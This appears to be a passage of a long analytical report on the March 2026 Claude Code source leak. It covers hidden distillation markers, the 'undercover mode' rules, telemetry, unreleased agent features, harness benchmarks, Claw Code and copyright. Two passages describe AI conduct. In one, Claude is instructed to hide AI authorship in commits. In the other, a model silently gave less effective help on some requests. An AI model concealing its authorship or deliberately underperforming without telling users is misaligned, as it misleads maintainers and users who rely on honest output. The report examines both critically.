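The markers may also have identified the wrong people. Companies route requests through their own gateways for reasons such as controlling costs, and researchers do so for experiments. Someone intent on copying could easily avoid the markers, so the people identified would often be developers with unusual but legitimate setups. Developers who didn't know about the markers couldn't correct a mistaken identification.

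Anthropic could have disclosed that Claude Code checks the server address and time zone to detect resale and distillation, without revealing where it put the result. Researchers would then have looked for the markers and might have found them sooner. But the secret lasted only about three months, and its discovery damaged trust in Anthropic more than a line in the documentation would have. The case for disclosure is weaker for the decoy tools, which don't report anything about the user's computer.

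Anthropic had faced a similar complaint weeks earlier. It had mentioned in its safety report on Fable 5 that the model would, without notifying users, give less effective help with some requests about developing frontier language models. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and agreed to make this safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff", it told Wired (quoted in Willison, 2026, *281 posts tagged “claude”*). The safeguard was worse for users than the markers are known to have been, because it lowered the quality of the answers, but Anthropic had at least disclosed it in the report.

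### Undercover mode

Anthropic's staff use Claude Code to contribute to public software projects. Their copies include an "undercover mode" that keeps the company's internal information out of commit messages and pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change into a project. The build process removes this mode from customers' copies.

The mode is on by default and switches off only when the harness matches the project to a fixed list of perhaps twenty to thirty private Anthropic repositories. Staff can force the mode on but not off. According to *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, the reason is that leaving the mode off by mistake could put a secret codename permanently in a project's public history, whereas leaving it on by mistake omits a line of credit from a change.

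Part of the mode works automatically. The harness omits the "Co-Authored-By" line that it normally adds to commits, and it leaves the model's name out of the system prompt. It also gives Claude written instructions. The copy of the file in *source dump of claude code* lists seven things that Claude must never include:

| Forbidden in commits and pull requests | Is it an internal secret? |
|---|---|
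| Internal model codenames | Yes |
| Unreleased version numbers | Yes |
| Names of internal repositories and projects | Yes |
| Internal tools, Slack channels and links | Yes |
| Any hint of which model Claude is | Only if the model is unreleased |
| Co-author lines or other attribution | Only if they name an unreleased model |
| The phrase "Claude Code", or any mention of being an AI | No |

Some readers concluded that the mode exists to protect internal names, and others that it exists to conceal AI authorship. The first four items support the name-protection explanation. So does the comment at the top of the file, where the developers explain that the mode is meant to prevent leaks of codenames and other internal information. They also give codename leaks as the reason it has no off switch.

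But protecting names doesn't require all seven rules. Crediting Claude Code reveals no secret, because it is a public product. Yet the instructions' examples of messages Claude must not write include "Generated with Claude Code" and a credit to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had already released. The instructions also tell Claude to write commit messages "as a human developer would". Outside undercover mode, the harness could already give credit without revealing a secret name. If it doesn't recognise a model's name, it puts a public model's name in the co-author line instead.

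The instructions therefore conceal AI authorship, but the code doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead other developers. Anthropic may have chosen a blanket ban because a model can follow it more reliably than a ban with exceptions. *Inside Claude Code*, a newsletter's summary of the leak, suggests that the mode lets Anthropic test advanced models and work with partners it hasn't announced. That would explain hiding the model's name, but not hiding that an AI wrote the code.

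Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, accepted the need to hide codenames but objected to "having the AI actively pretend to be human". That is a little too strong, because the rules cover commit messages and pull requests and don't tell Claude to deny being an AI if asked. Still, maintainers who wanted to review AI-written changes more carefully would not know they had received one. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* quotes Kim's criticism and reports that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment.

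### Frustration detection

Claude Code also checks users' messages for signs of anger by comparing each one with a fixed pattern of swearwords and complaints, such as "wtf", "so frustrating" and "this sucks". If it finds a match, it records `is_negative: true` in Anthropic's usage data, but the match doesn't change how Claude responds.

Many developers were amused that a company that builds language models would detect emotions with a word list. Kim explained to Scientific American that matching a pattern costs almost nothing, while asking a model to judge every message would be expensive with so many users.

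The pattern must often misjudge individual users. During the login repair, the harness would count "wtf, who wrote this test?" as negative even if the user were delighted with Claude, but it wouldn't count "No, that's still broken". These errors matter less for comparing releases. Suppose 2% of messages match one week and 3% match after an update. The pattern's errors were probably similar in both weeks, so Anthropic would have good reason to look for a problem in the update.

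Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in a public reply that the pattern is "one of the signals we use" to tell whether people are having a good experience, and that the team displays the results on a dashboard it calls the "f***s" chart. Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language* relays this reply and also reports that staff copies classify the user's mood in more detail and, when an employee seems frustrated, ask them to share the session's transcript.

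Cherny's explanation is plausible and matches the code. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology raises the separate concern that a company can collect a signal for one purpose and later use it for another. Anthropic could, for example, start treating frustrated users differently without collecting anything new. Readers of the March code can confirm that the harness didn't do this then, but they can't see what Anthropic does with the data on its servers.

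### Telemetry and file contents

The frustration flag is part of Claude Code's telemetry, the usage data a program sends its developer. When Claude Code starts, it also sends other data, including user and session identifiers, the program's version and the type of computer.

A security researcher who uses the name Antlers went much further, telling The Register that Anthropic has a copy of every file Claude looks at. This claim combines receiving files with keeping them. Claude runs on remote servers, so the harness has to send it the contents of any file it reads, as any coding agent with a remote model must. In the login repair, that includes the login code and the test. The leaked code doesn't show how long Anthropic keeps the contents, which depends on its servers and policies.

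Users who want to keep a file private need to stop Claude from reading it. Turning off telemetry would not be enough, because Claude Code sends the file's contents to the model in its request.

### KAIROS

By one count, 44 feature flags in the snapshot controlled functions that seemed ready but that Anthropic had left out of customers' copies. The most ambitious was KAIROS, an assistant that keeps running in the background.

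In the normal agent loop, Claude does nothing until the user sends a message. KAIROS would send Claude a short prompt, called a tick, at regular intervals. At each tick, Claude would decide whether to act or stay quiet. It would keep a daily log, adding new entries without changing old ones. KAIROS would also have three tools of its own, for sending the user a file, sending a notification and following a pull request.

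If a colleague proposed a change to the login code overnight and the login test failed, KAIROS could notice the failure at the next tick, look for the cause and notify the user before the working day began. If the user were at the computer, KAIROS would postpone any action that would hold up their work for more than 15 seconds.

An assistant like this would worsen some problems that ordinary sessions already have. Each tick needs a model call, so the assistant would cost money even when it had nothing to do. It would also act when nobody was watching, which makes deny rules and the sandbox more important.

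An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the capabilities behind the flags included a persistent assistant. The company has since released related features. Its release notes for September 18, 2026 include fixes for background sessions, which users start with `claude --bg`, and for Remote Control, which lets people direct Claude Code from a phone or another browser. Unlike these features, KAIROS would find work without waiting for a request.

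### autoDream

Claude's notes from earlier sessions can become repetitive or out of date. autoDream is a subagent that would tidy them in the background. *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* gives three conditions for it to start:

- At least 24 hours have passed since the last tidy.
- The user has had at least five sessions since then.
- No other session is already tidying the notes.

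The time and session limits keep costs down, and the check for other sessions prevents two subagents from rewriting the same notes at once.

autoDream then works in four phases. It reads the index of the notes, looks for new information in logs and transcripts, updates the notes, and shortens the index to fewer than 200 lines and about 25 KB. The index matters because the harness keeps it in the context all the time, whereas it loads the notes themselves only when Claude needs them.

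For example, after the login repair, Claude might have saved a note that "the login test broke yesterday". autoDream would replace "yesterday" with the actual date, since the word would soon be misleading. If a later note recorded that the team had deleted the test, autoDream would remove the earlier one.

The main risk is that it removes the wrong note. If Claude misunderstood the later session, it could replace a correct fact with a false one. The design limits the damage. The subagent's shell access is read-only, so it can't use the shell to change the project, and the harness instructs Claude to treat notes as hints to check. The original transcripts also remain on disk.

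Anthropic had released the notes themselves before the leak, but *Inside Claude Code* lists autoDream among the functions switched off in the published build. The spokesperson's list in the Axios report includes a similar function, in which Claude would review its latest session for possible improvements and carry what it learned into other conversations.

### BUDDY, voice input and remote planning

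BUDDY is a virtual pet that sits beside the input box and comments on the user's work. The code contains 18 species, with rare variants, hats and scores for qualities such as patience and snark. The harness computes the species from the user's ID, so the same person always gets the same pet. Claude writes the pet's personality when it hatches.

Dates in the code put a teaser for BUDDY in the first week of April 2026 and a full launch in May. BUDDY appeared as an April Fools' feature the day after the leak. It is the clearest case of the leaked code correctly pointing to a release, though this release was easy to predict because it was a day away and the code contained the dates.

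Voice input was behind a flag named VOICE_MODE. Another unreleased function, Ultraplan, would send a difficult planning task to a remote session running Opus 4.6. Claude could work on the plan for up to 30 minutes, and the user would approve the result in a browser before work continued on their own computer. During the login system rewrite, this would leave the terminal free while Claude compared designs.

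The VOICE_MODE flag doesn't prove that voice input was still unreleased in March, because the spokesperson's list of flagged features also included remote control, which Anthropic had already rolled out.

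## How much of an agent's performance comes from its harness

After the leak, many analysts concluded that Claude Code's advantage lies in its harness and not in the Claude models. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, a guide from the same period, makes the case more carefully than most. The argument needs three premises:

1. The leading models have similar abilities.
2. The harness makes a large difference to what a model achieves.
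3. A rival's model would do about as well in the same harness.

Raschka puts forward the first two premises as his own view and calls the third speculative. He suspects that GLM-5, a model anyone can download, would roughly match Opus 4.6 in Claude Code if it had a similar harness. But he adds that training a model for a particular harness usually helps, and that OpenAI kept a separate version of GPT-5.3 for Codex. This weakens the third premise, because a rival's model would not have been trained for Claude Code's tools.

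"Performance" can also mean task success, safety, cost, speed or ease of use, and a harness can improve one while making another worse. In the login repair, task success means that the test passes because Claude fixed the bug. A permission question makes the repair safer but slower, and doesn't help Claude find the bug.

*What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) argues that the harness "separates a demo that impresses from a product that holds up". The paper defines the term but reports no measurements. Its claim is about trust, so it could be true even if harnesses added little to task success.

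### A hundred lines against half a million

Most of the evidence on task success comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. An agent solves a task if its change to the code passes the project's tests.

The 100-line Mini-SWE-Agent has reported scores in the same range as those of systems that Barbaste and colleagues describe as a thousand times larger. If that comparison were fair, it would be strong evidence against the second premise.

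Comparing small and large harnesses by their scores isn't fair, because the developers reported their own scores, on different dates and with different models. If a small harness scores 70% with this year's model and a large one scores 70% with last year's, the large harness may have made up for a weaker model. Running both with the same model would show whether it did.

A large harness also has few chances to help on this benchmark. An engineer would need less than an hour for 91% of the tasks, according to the benchmark's difficulty ratings, so compaction matters less than in a long session. The score also doesn't reflect whether a harness asks before running a dangerous command. Still, the small harness's results show that a capable model can fix many well-described bugs with little more than a shell.

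Work by Lin and colleagues, summarised by Barbaste and colleagues, supports the second premise. Lin's team built a system that automatically improves a harness using records of the agent's behaviour. It started with a harness much like Mini-SWE-Agent and could change the tools, memory, subagents and middleware (code that runs between the model's steps). The final harness scored 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

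That score includes what the model could already do with the starting harness, so only the improvement counts as evidence. The more useful result comes from an ablation, an experiment that tests components separately. Tools, middleware and long-term memory accounted for the improvement, while the system prompt alone did not. The improved harness also worked with other model families, which gives the third premise some support but doesn't show that the different models ended up equally good.

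These scores predate GPT-6, Opus 5.5 and the other models released since September 2026, so they are weak evidence of how well today's agents perform.

### Thirty-five releases with one model

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and changed only the harness. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding agent, with the same self-hosted copy of a Qwen model. They left out Claude Code because its source is closed. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with a ten-minute limit per task.

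Qwen Code's releases solved between 23% and 39% of the bug-fixing tasks, averaging 30.5%, with no statistically significant trend. One of the earliest releases had the best score. Meanwhile, the average number of tokens per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones, which made the agent more expensive to use.

The researchers trace the extra cost partly to longer instructions and tool definitions, which made the opening prompt about 8% larger, and partly to 18% more model calls. These effects compound because the harness resends the conversation with every call, but together they would raise token use by only 30 to 40%. Something else, perhaps longer tool results, probably explains the rest.

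The harness changes probably affected task success, but by less than the 16-percentage-point gap between the best and worst releases suggests. The researchers attribute the variation in scores to the harness because the two runs gave consistent results overall, but the two runs of a task had different outcomes 12.3% of the time. With that much randomness, a release's score would typically be off by about 2.5 points, and the best and worst of 35 identical releases would be about 10 points apart.

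Individual releases are even harder to interpret. The study describes a jump from 27% to 34% between versions 0.5.0 and 0.5.1, and suggests that a five-line change to the model's default settings may have helped. Chance alone would produce about one jump of that size in a series this long. Elsewhere, the study gives version 0.5.0 a score of 32.5%, which would reduce the jump to about 1.5 points.

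Months of further harness development brought no clear gain in bug fixing, but the experiment covered only one harness and one fairly small model. The time limit may also have hurt later releases, since they made more calls. All 35 releases already had an agent loop, tools and context management, so the study can't show what those basics contribute.

One result suggests that the harness strongly influenced whether the agent attempted a fix. Depending on the release, the agent changed the code in 52% to 94% of tasks, but correct fixes were much less common in every release.

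### Anthropic's three mistakes

In March and April 2026, Claude Code's users complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, blames three changes to the harness:

| Change | In effect | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| The default reasoning effort, which controls how much Claude thinks, went from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | "Slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests |
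| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness and repetition, with no figure |
| New word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

All three changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the third also affected Opus 4.7. Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API had no such problems, so Willison (2026) concluded that the models did not cause them. That is fair, although the first change is a borderline case because the harness chose a setting that made the model think less.

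The bug came from a change meant to save money. When a user returned after more than an hour, the prompt cache had expired, so the harness was supposed to drop old reasoning once to avoid reprocessing it. Instead, it dropped the reasoning again on every later turn. During a login repair, for example, Claude's context still showed that it had edited a file but not why. The repeated deletions also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits so quickly. Anthropic released the leaked version, 2.1.88, after introducing the bug and before fixing it, so that version presumably contained it.

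In the leaked snapshot, the word limits applied only to Anthropic's staff. Anthropic tested them for several weeks, found no loss of quality and released them to customers with Opus 4.7. It found the 3% drop, in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, only later, when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests.

This is one of the few published measurements of what a single line in Claude Code's prompt does, though the effect is small and comes from one test. It doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues, because a prompt that can't improve an agent much may still make it worse. The other two changes were in place longer and may have done more damage, but Anthropic gives no scores for them.

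Ordinary software tests are poor at catching problems like these. The reasoning bug got past human and AI code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that Qwen Code had more than 300 tests, but none measured how well the agent did on representative tasks. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

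### The same model at 70% and 100%

By far the largest harness effects with a fixed model come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games with no instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends partly on how few moves it needs compared with people. The standard-setup scores below come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The last column comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't state the setup, but its scores for GPT-6.2 and Gemini match the adapted scores that Faisal gives.

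| Model | Standard setup | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The setup even changes which model comes first. Claude leads on the standard one, while GPT-6.2 has the best score overall.

When ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, it explained the difference between the setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the context features that the model's developer designed for it. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

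Suppose the model works out on its tenth move that touching a red block ends the game. In the standard harness, it may have to discover this again if it doesn't write it down.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Four of them show the pattern:

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score and cost | Adapter: score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
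| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. It also cost less to run with the adapter at every level. On the games Astra solved both with and without the adapter, it was about 3.7 times as fast with it and used 49% fewer tokens. In this case the harness improved success, cost and speed together, whereas Anthropic's lower reasoning effort had traded quality for speed.

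Much as in Anthropic's bug, the harness discarded reasoning that the model would have used later.

OpenAI had raised the issue in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction tripled the scores of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes the dispute that followed. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair.

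Both are right for different purposes. A customer choosing an agent wants to know how well the model works with the features it normally has. A researcher comparing models wants equal conditions, though these can still suit some models better than others. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

Outside developers have reported gains as large as OpenAI's. SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026), an AI-generated digest of a TechCrunch story, says that Nvidia researchers raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% with a harness that managed its memory and supervised its work. The digest doesn't say which games they used, which matters because developers can tune a harness to games they have already seen.

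These results are weaker evidence about coding agents than they seem, because ARC Prize deliberately made its standard harness minimal. Claude Code and Codex both have compaction, and Claude Code normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation. The 30-point gap therefore shows how much a model can lose in a bare harness, not that Claude Code has any advantage over Codex.

### Why there is no single percentage

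ARC-AGI-3 also shows how much the model matters when the harness stays the same. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Putting the two comparisons together gives a rough table:

| | Standard harness | With reasoning kept and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The 23% estimate assumes that OpenAI's tripling would also apply to ARC Prize's score. If it is about right, the better harness added 15 points to the older model's score and 37 to the newer one's. Switching to the newer model added 55 points in the standard harness and 77 in the better one. Because the newer model gained more from the better harness, no fixed share of the 99.9% can be attributed to the harness.

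When the model and the harness change together, it is easy to misjudge how much each contributed. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column, but the first score comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapter. A reader could mistakenly attribute the whole 92-point difference to the model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that a web-browsing benchmark ran 1.9 times as fast as before, but credits the new model and an updated Codex harness together. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for basing its claims about artificial general intelligence on the 99.9% score. Its headline gives the harness too much credit, since GPT-5.6 scored far lower with similar settings.

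### What each side can claim

People who emphasise the harness can fairly claim that it can determine whether a strong model succeeds or fails. In the ARC-AGI-3 results, Anthropic's account and the Qwen Code study, the model's weights stayed fixed and the harness changed success, cost or both. The largest gains came from letting the model keep what it had already worked out. They can also give the harness most of the credit for permission rules, recovery from errors and the user interface, which a model can't supply by itself.

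People who emphasise the model can argue that a better model brought the larger gain on ARC-AGI-3, and that much of a large harness may not improve task success. Qwen Code's later releases directly support the second claim. Mini-SWE-Agent's scores are weaker evidence for it because the comparison doesn't hold the model fixed.

The first premise is true only of the best models. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of static puzzles that don't require long sequences of actions, the latest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score within about two points of one another. But in July, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI scored 60.4%, while GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%. A company with a weaker model could copy Claude Code's harness exactly and still have a worse agent.

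Raschka's third premise remains a guess. To test it, someone would have to run GLM-5 and Opus 4.6 on the same tasks, first in Claude Code and then in a much simpler harness. If GLM-5 performed as well as Opus 4.6 only in Claude Code, the harness would be the reason, but if it did so in both, the models were already equally good at those tasks.

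## What competitors could copy and what they did copy

A competitor that wanted to imitate Claude Code's harness didn't have to wait for the leak. Anthropic had documented some of it, and developers could work out more from the program on their own computers:

| Where a competitor could find it | Examples |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's documentation | Hook events, the plugin format, permission rules |
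| The published program, its files and its requests | Customers' system prompt, tool definitions, session transcripts |
| Only the readable source | Comments with test results, staff-only instructions, many unreleased functions |
| Not in the source | Model training, server software, usage data |

Anthropic has to document anything that users configure, because nobody can write a hook without knowing the names of the events that trigger it. Hereiz and colleagues could use public documentation to describe a plugin down to its file names. Hooks go in `hooks/hooks.json`, connections to language servers (programs that find definitions and check types) go in `.lsp.json`, and a marketplace lists its plugins in `marketplace.json`.

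The information in the second group was harder to recover, but developers had extracted the system prompt that customers receive months before the leak. Anyone who records Claude Code's requests can also read its tool definitions. Axios notes that outsiders had already reverse-engineered the program. In March 2025, more than a year before the leak, Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice over an earlier copy (Anthropic, 2025).

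The leak mainly exposed the comments, the staff-only code and the functions that the build process removes from customers' copies. The comments may be the most useful to other engineers, because they record what Anthropic learned from running the program at a very large scale. A small company might never notice that a few sessions retry a failed summary thousands of times, but it could add a limit within minutes of reading the comment about it.

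Competitors didn't get the models, the software on Anthropic's servers or the company's usage data. They could copy the pattern that detects swearing, for example, but not the records Anthropic had collected with it.

### Claw Code

The most direct imitation appeared within hours of the leak. Its author was Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer whom the Wall Street Journal had recently featured as the world's heaviest user of Claude Code, with 25 billion tokens used. wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* reports that he got up at 4 a.m. and rewrote the program's core in Python before sunrise. Jin, who publishes on GitHub as instructkr, used oh-my-codex, a set of workflows built on OpenAI's rival coding agent Codex, to do much of the work.

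The project, Claw Code, collected more than 100,000 stars on GitHub. This took a single day according to most accounts, though Barbaste and colleagues say it took days. Users star a project to bookmark it or show approval, so the count doesn't measure how well the program works.

Live in the Future's *The Clean Room Doesn't Exist Anymore* describes the first version as a structural skeleton, with the command line, query engine, tool execution and session management but not the rest of the codebase. Jin then rewrote it in Rust, a faster language. A later copy of the repository, *Claw Code*, is 96% Rust and has its own tests. It also carries a notice that it isn't affiliated with Anthropic and doesn't claim to own the original source.

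### The takedown notice

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law, lets copyright owners ask websites to remove infringing copies. GitHub received a DMCA notice late on the day of the leak. According to Ars Technica, the notice named one repository, by the user nirholas, and nearly 100 of its forks, which are copies that stay linked to the original. It also alleged that all or most of the other forks infringed to the same extent, so GitHub disabled the entire network of about 8,100 repositories.

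Many of these were legitimate forks of the public repository where Anthropic keeps its plugins and examples. They were probably taken down because the repository with the leaked code belonged to the same fork network. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that a developer known as Theo lost a fork in which he had only edited a skill. Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, said it was "neither OK, nor legal" to use the DMCA against code that infringes no copyright.

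Anthropic's Boris Cherny called the takedown's overreach "not intentional". Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* reports that Anthropic asked GitHub to restrict the takedown to the original repository and the 96 forks it had listed. Those 97 were about 1% of the repositories GitHub had disabled. Anthropic corrected the mistake quickly, but had caused it by making a broad allegation about the other forks.

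GitHub disabled 8,100 repositories in response to one DMCA notice. Some later accounts, including *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* and heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, mistakenly give 8,100 as the number of notices Anthropic sent.

The takedown didn't stop the code from circulating. Researchers were still working from a copy in July. Anthropic aimed the takedown at direct copies, according to the law firm Bean Kinney's article *512,000 lines, one night, zero permission*, and Claw Code stayed online.

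### What a clean room requires

Jin called Claw Code a "clean-room" rewrite. Copyright protects the way a program is written but not the idea or method behind it. A clean room is a procedure for showing that a new program took only the ideas. One team studies the original and writes a description of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original, then writes new code from the description. If parts of the two programs look alike, the second team can show that it didn't copy them.

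For the Edit tool, the first team could write that an edit must fail unless the old text occurs exactly once in the file. The second team would choose its own function names, error messages and order of checks. A developer who had read Anthropic's version might reproduce some of those details without meaning to.

Claw Code's first version had no such separation. Jin describes going from "reading the original harness structure" to a working Python program with tests in one session. According to a press report quoted on Slashdot (2026), he said he wanted to keep the information available without risking a takedown.

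A rewrite that borrows only the original's architecture may be lawful even if its author read every line of the source. But a close translation into another programming language can infringe copyright. Jin can't argue that he never saw Anthropic's code, so he would have to defend his rewrite by comparing it with the original part by part. wshoffner.dev's statement that Anthropic "can't touch those rewrites" is therefore too confident.

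AI tools make clean rooms harder to judge. *Clean room coding in the age of AI*, an article from the law firm Reed Smith, asks whether AI agents could serve as both teams, and whether an agent counts as clean if its training data may have included the original. A model trained before March 31 could not have been trained on the leaked version, although it might have been trained on earlier copies. Later models may well have been trained on the leaked code, since it spread so widely.

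A clean room also protects only against copyright claims. Reed Smith notes that trade secret and patent claims are independent of copyright. Trade secret law probably offers Anthropic little help, because it protects only information that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The Innovation Attorney, in *The Claude Source Code Leak*, argues that Anthropic severely damaged any such claim by publishing the code.

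### Who owns code that Claude wrote?

Anthropic's copyright in Claude Code is uncertain too. In March 2025, a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that US copyright law requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code, so O'Reilly's *Who owns the code Claude wrote* questions whether Anthropic can demand the removal of code that copyright may not protect.

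Anthropic can probably enforce its copyright against complete copies. Even if people wrote only a tenth of the code, a complete copy would include that tenth. In *Thaler*, the applicant named a machine as the only author of a picture, so the court didn't have to decide how much human work is enough when people direct and edit a model's output. Mondaq's *AI code leak exposes the fault lines of copyright* concludes that Anthropic may have a valid copyright, with significant caveats.

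A claim against Claw Code would be harder because Anthropic would have to show that the rewrite copied protected parts, and much of what the two programs share may be Claude's work or general ideas. Jin may also have little copyright in Claw Code if Codex wrote most of it.

No court appears to have ruled on Claw Code, and neither side has announced a settlement. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reported in July 2026 that companies were responding to the wider legal uncertainty by documenting their engineers' contributions, keeping people involved in valuable projects and relying more on trade secrets.

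### What Codex and OpenHands copied

Larger competitors borrowed from Claude Code too. Barbaste and colleagues, who compared April and July versions of eight harnesses, conclude that developers had mostly reached similar designs independently by April but were imitating one another by July. They don't establish whether the leak was the route. For each similarity, the leak has to compete with simpler explanations:

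| What the July versions did | Likeliest explanation | What the leak could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Codex used Claude Code's names for hook events | Public documentation | Almost nothing |
| Codex imported Claude Code sessions and settings | Files on users' disks | The meaning of unusual records |
| OpenHands read Claude Code's plugin format | Public documentation | Almost nothing |
| OpenHands' tool for starting subagents took the same arguments | Recorded requests | Little |
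| OpenHands separated the fixed and changing parts of its prompt | Public advice on caching, or the leak | The exact design |
| Codex deferred tool definitions | Independent invention or public information | A working example |

Codex copied Claude Code's hook names exactly, which makes it easier for a team to bring over its existing hooks. But it may not have copied the whole system, since Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe Codex's hooks as limited. They also count 11 event types in Gemini CLI and 12 in Qwen Code, compared with 27 in the leaked Claude Code snapshot.

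Codex's importer finds Claude Code's transcripts in the user's home folder, converts them to Codex's format, and keeps a record of what it has imported. It also offers to translate the user's settings. Transcripts are plain text, so OpenAI's engineers could have built the importer by installing Claude Code and looking at the files. The leaked source would have helped with rare cases, such as the markers that reconnect messages after compaction. The importer clearly has a commercial purpose, since people switch more readily if they can bring their work along.

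OpenHands gains something similar by reading Claude Code's plugin format, because developers have already written thousands of plugins in it.

OpenHands' prompt boundary is the item on the list that most plausibly came from the leak, because the marker in Claude Code's source is an internal detail. But OpenHands could have arrived at it without the leak. An Anthropic engineer had explained in February why fixed text should come first, and anyone who recorded a request could see where Claude Code placed its caching labels.

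Among the eight systems that Barbaste and colleagues compared over time, only Codex adopted deferred tool loading. They report that it went from one system to three, but the third is Hermes, which they added to the study only in July. In one section they list deferred loading among the patterns that spread between harnesses, but in another they write that Codex "independently converged" on it. Codex's setting has a different name from Claude Code's, so OpenAI is less likely to have copied the code, but it could still have borrowed the idea.

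The easiest similarities to find are also the least likely to have come from the leak. Compatibility requires exact names and formats, so Anthropic had usually published them already, and they are easy to spot in a rival's code. But if a competitor learned to limit failed summaries from a comment in the leaked code, its own code wouldn't show where the idea came from. Outsiders also can't check the source code of closed harnesses. The comparison therefore shows that rivals copied Claude Code, but it can't rule out that they also learned from the leak.

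### How much the leak harmed Anthropic

The argument that the leak did serious harm is that it exposed Anthropic's plans and experimental results, which competitors could not easily have got any other way. Axios considers the plans more important. They showed Anthropic working towards longer unattended tasks, deeper memory and cooperation between agents. A rival could use them to decide what to build first, and use the code comments to avoid mistakes Anthropic had already made. CPO Magazine adds that attackers could find security flaws in the code, and that the leak came as Anthropic was preparing to go public.

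Codex's growth from 621,000 lines of Rust in April to about 1.12 million in July fits this account. OpenAI's additions included real-time voice and a memory system in which a background agent consolidates notes from earlier sessions. These resemble voice input and autoDream, two features behind flags in the leaked snapshot.

But memory and voice are obvious next steps for a coding agent, and OpenAI may have started on both before March 31. Codex's development history is public, so a researcher could look up when the work began. Barbaste and colleagues don't give those dates, and without them the resemblance only suggests copying.

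The leak probably did limited harm, partly because the code went out of date quickly. By July, Anthropic was more than a hundred version numbers past the leaked snapshot and had removed most of the system prompt for its newest models. Barbaste and colleagues estimate that a distinctive feature in this field now keeps its advantage for only weeks. Rivals would probably have caught up anyway, though the leak may have helped them do so sooner.

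A competitor starting from nothing in March 2026 already had several other complete harnesses to learn from. OpenAI, Google and Mistral all developed theirs in public, as did OpenCode and many smaller projects. They routinely borrow from one another. Comments in Hermes's source credit OpenCode for its way of matching edits, Codex for its approvals and OpenClaw for the prompt that directs its subagents.

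The third reason is that a copied harness still needs a model. Pi shows how much developers value access to Claude in particular. It imitates Claude Code's request headers, the opening of its prompt and the capitalisation of its tool names so that people can use it with a Claude subscription, which they still pay Anthropic for.

### Sales after the leak

Anthropic's sales show no sign of serious damage from the leak. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He considers that growth slow by Anthropic's standards. His explanations, which don't include the leak, are unpopular Opus models, problems with Fable's data retention rules, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and possibly a seasonal dip. *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (Deccan Chronicle,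 2026) reports that Anthropic also went ahead with its IPO filing on October 26.

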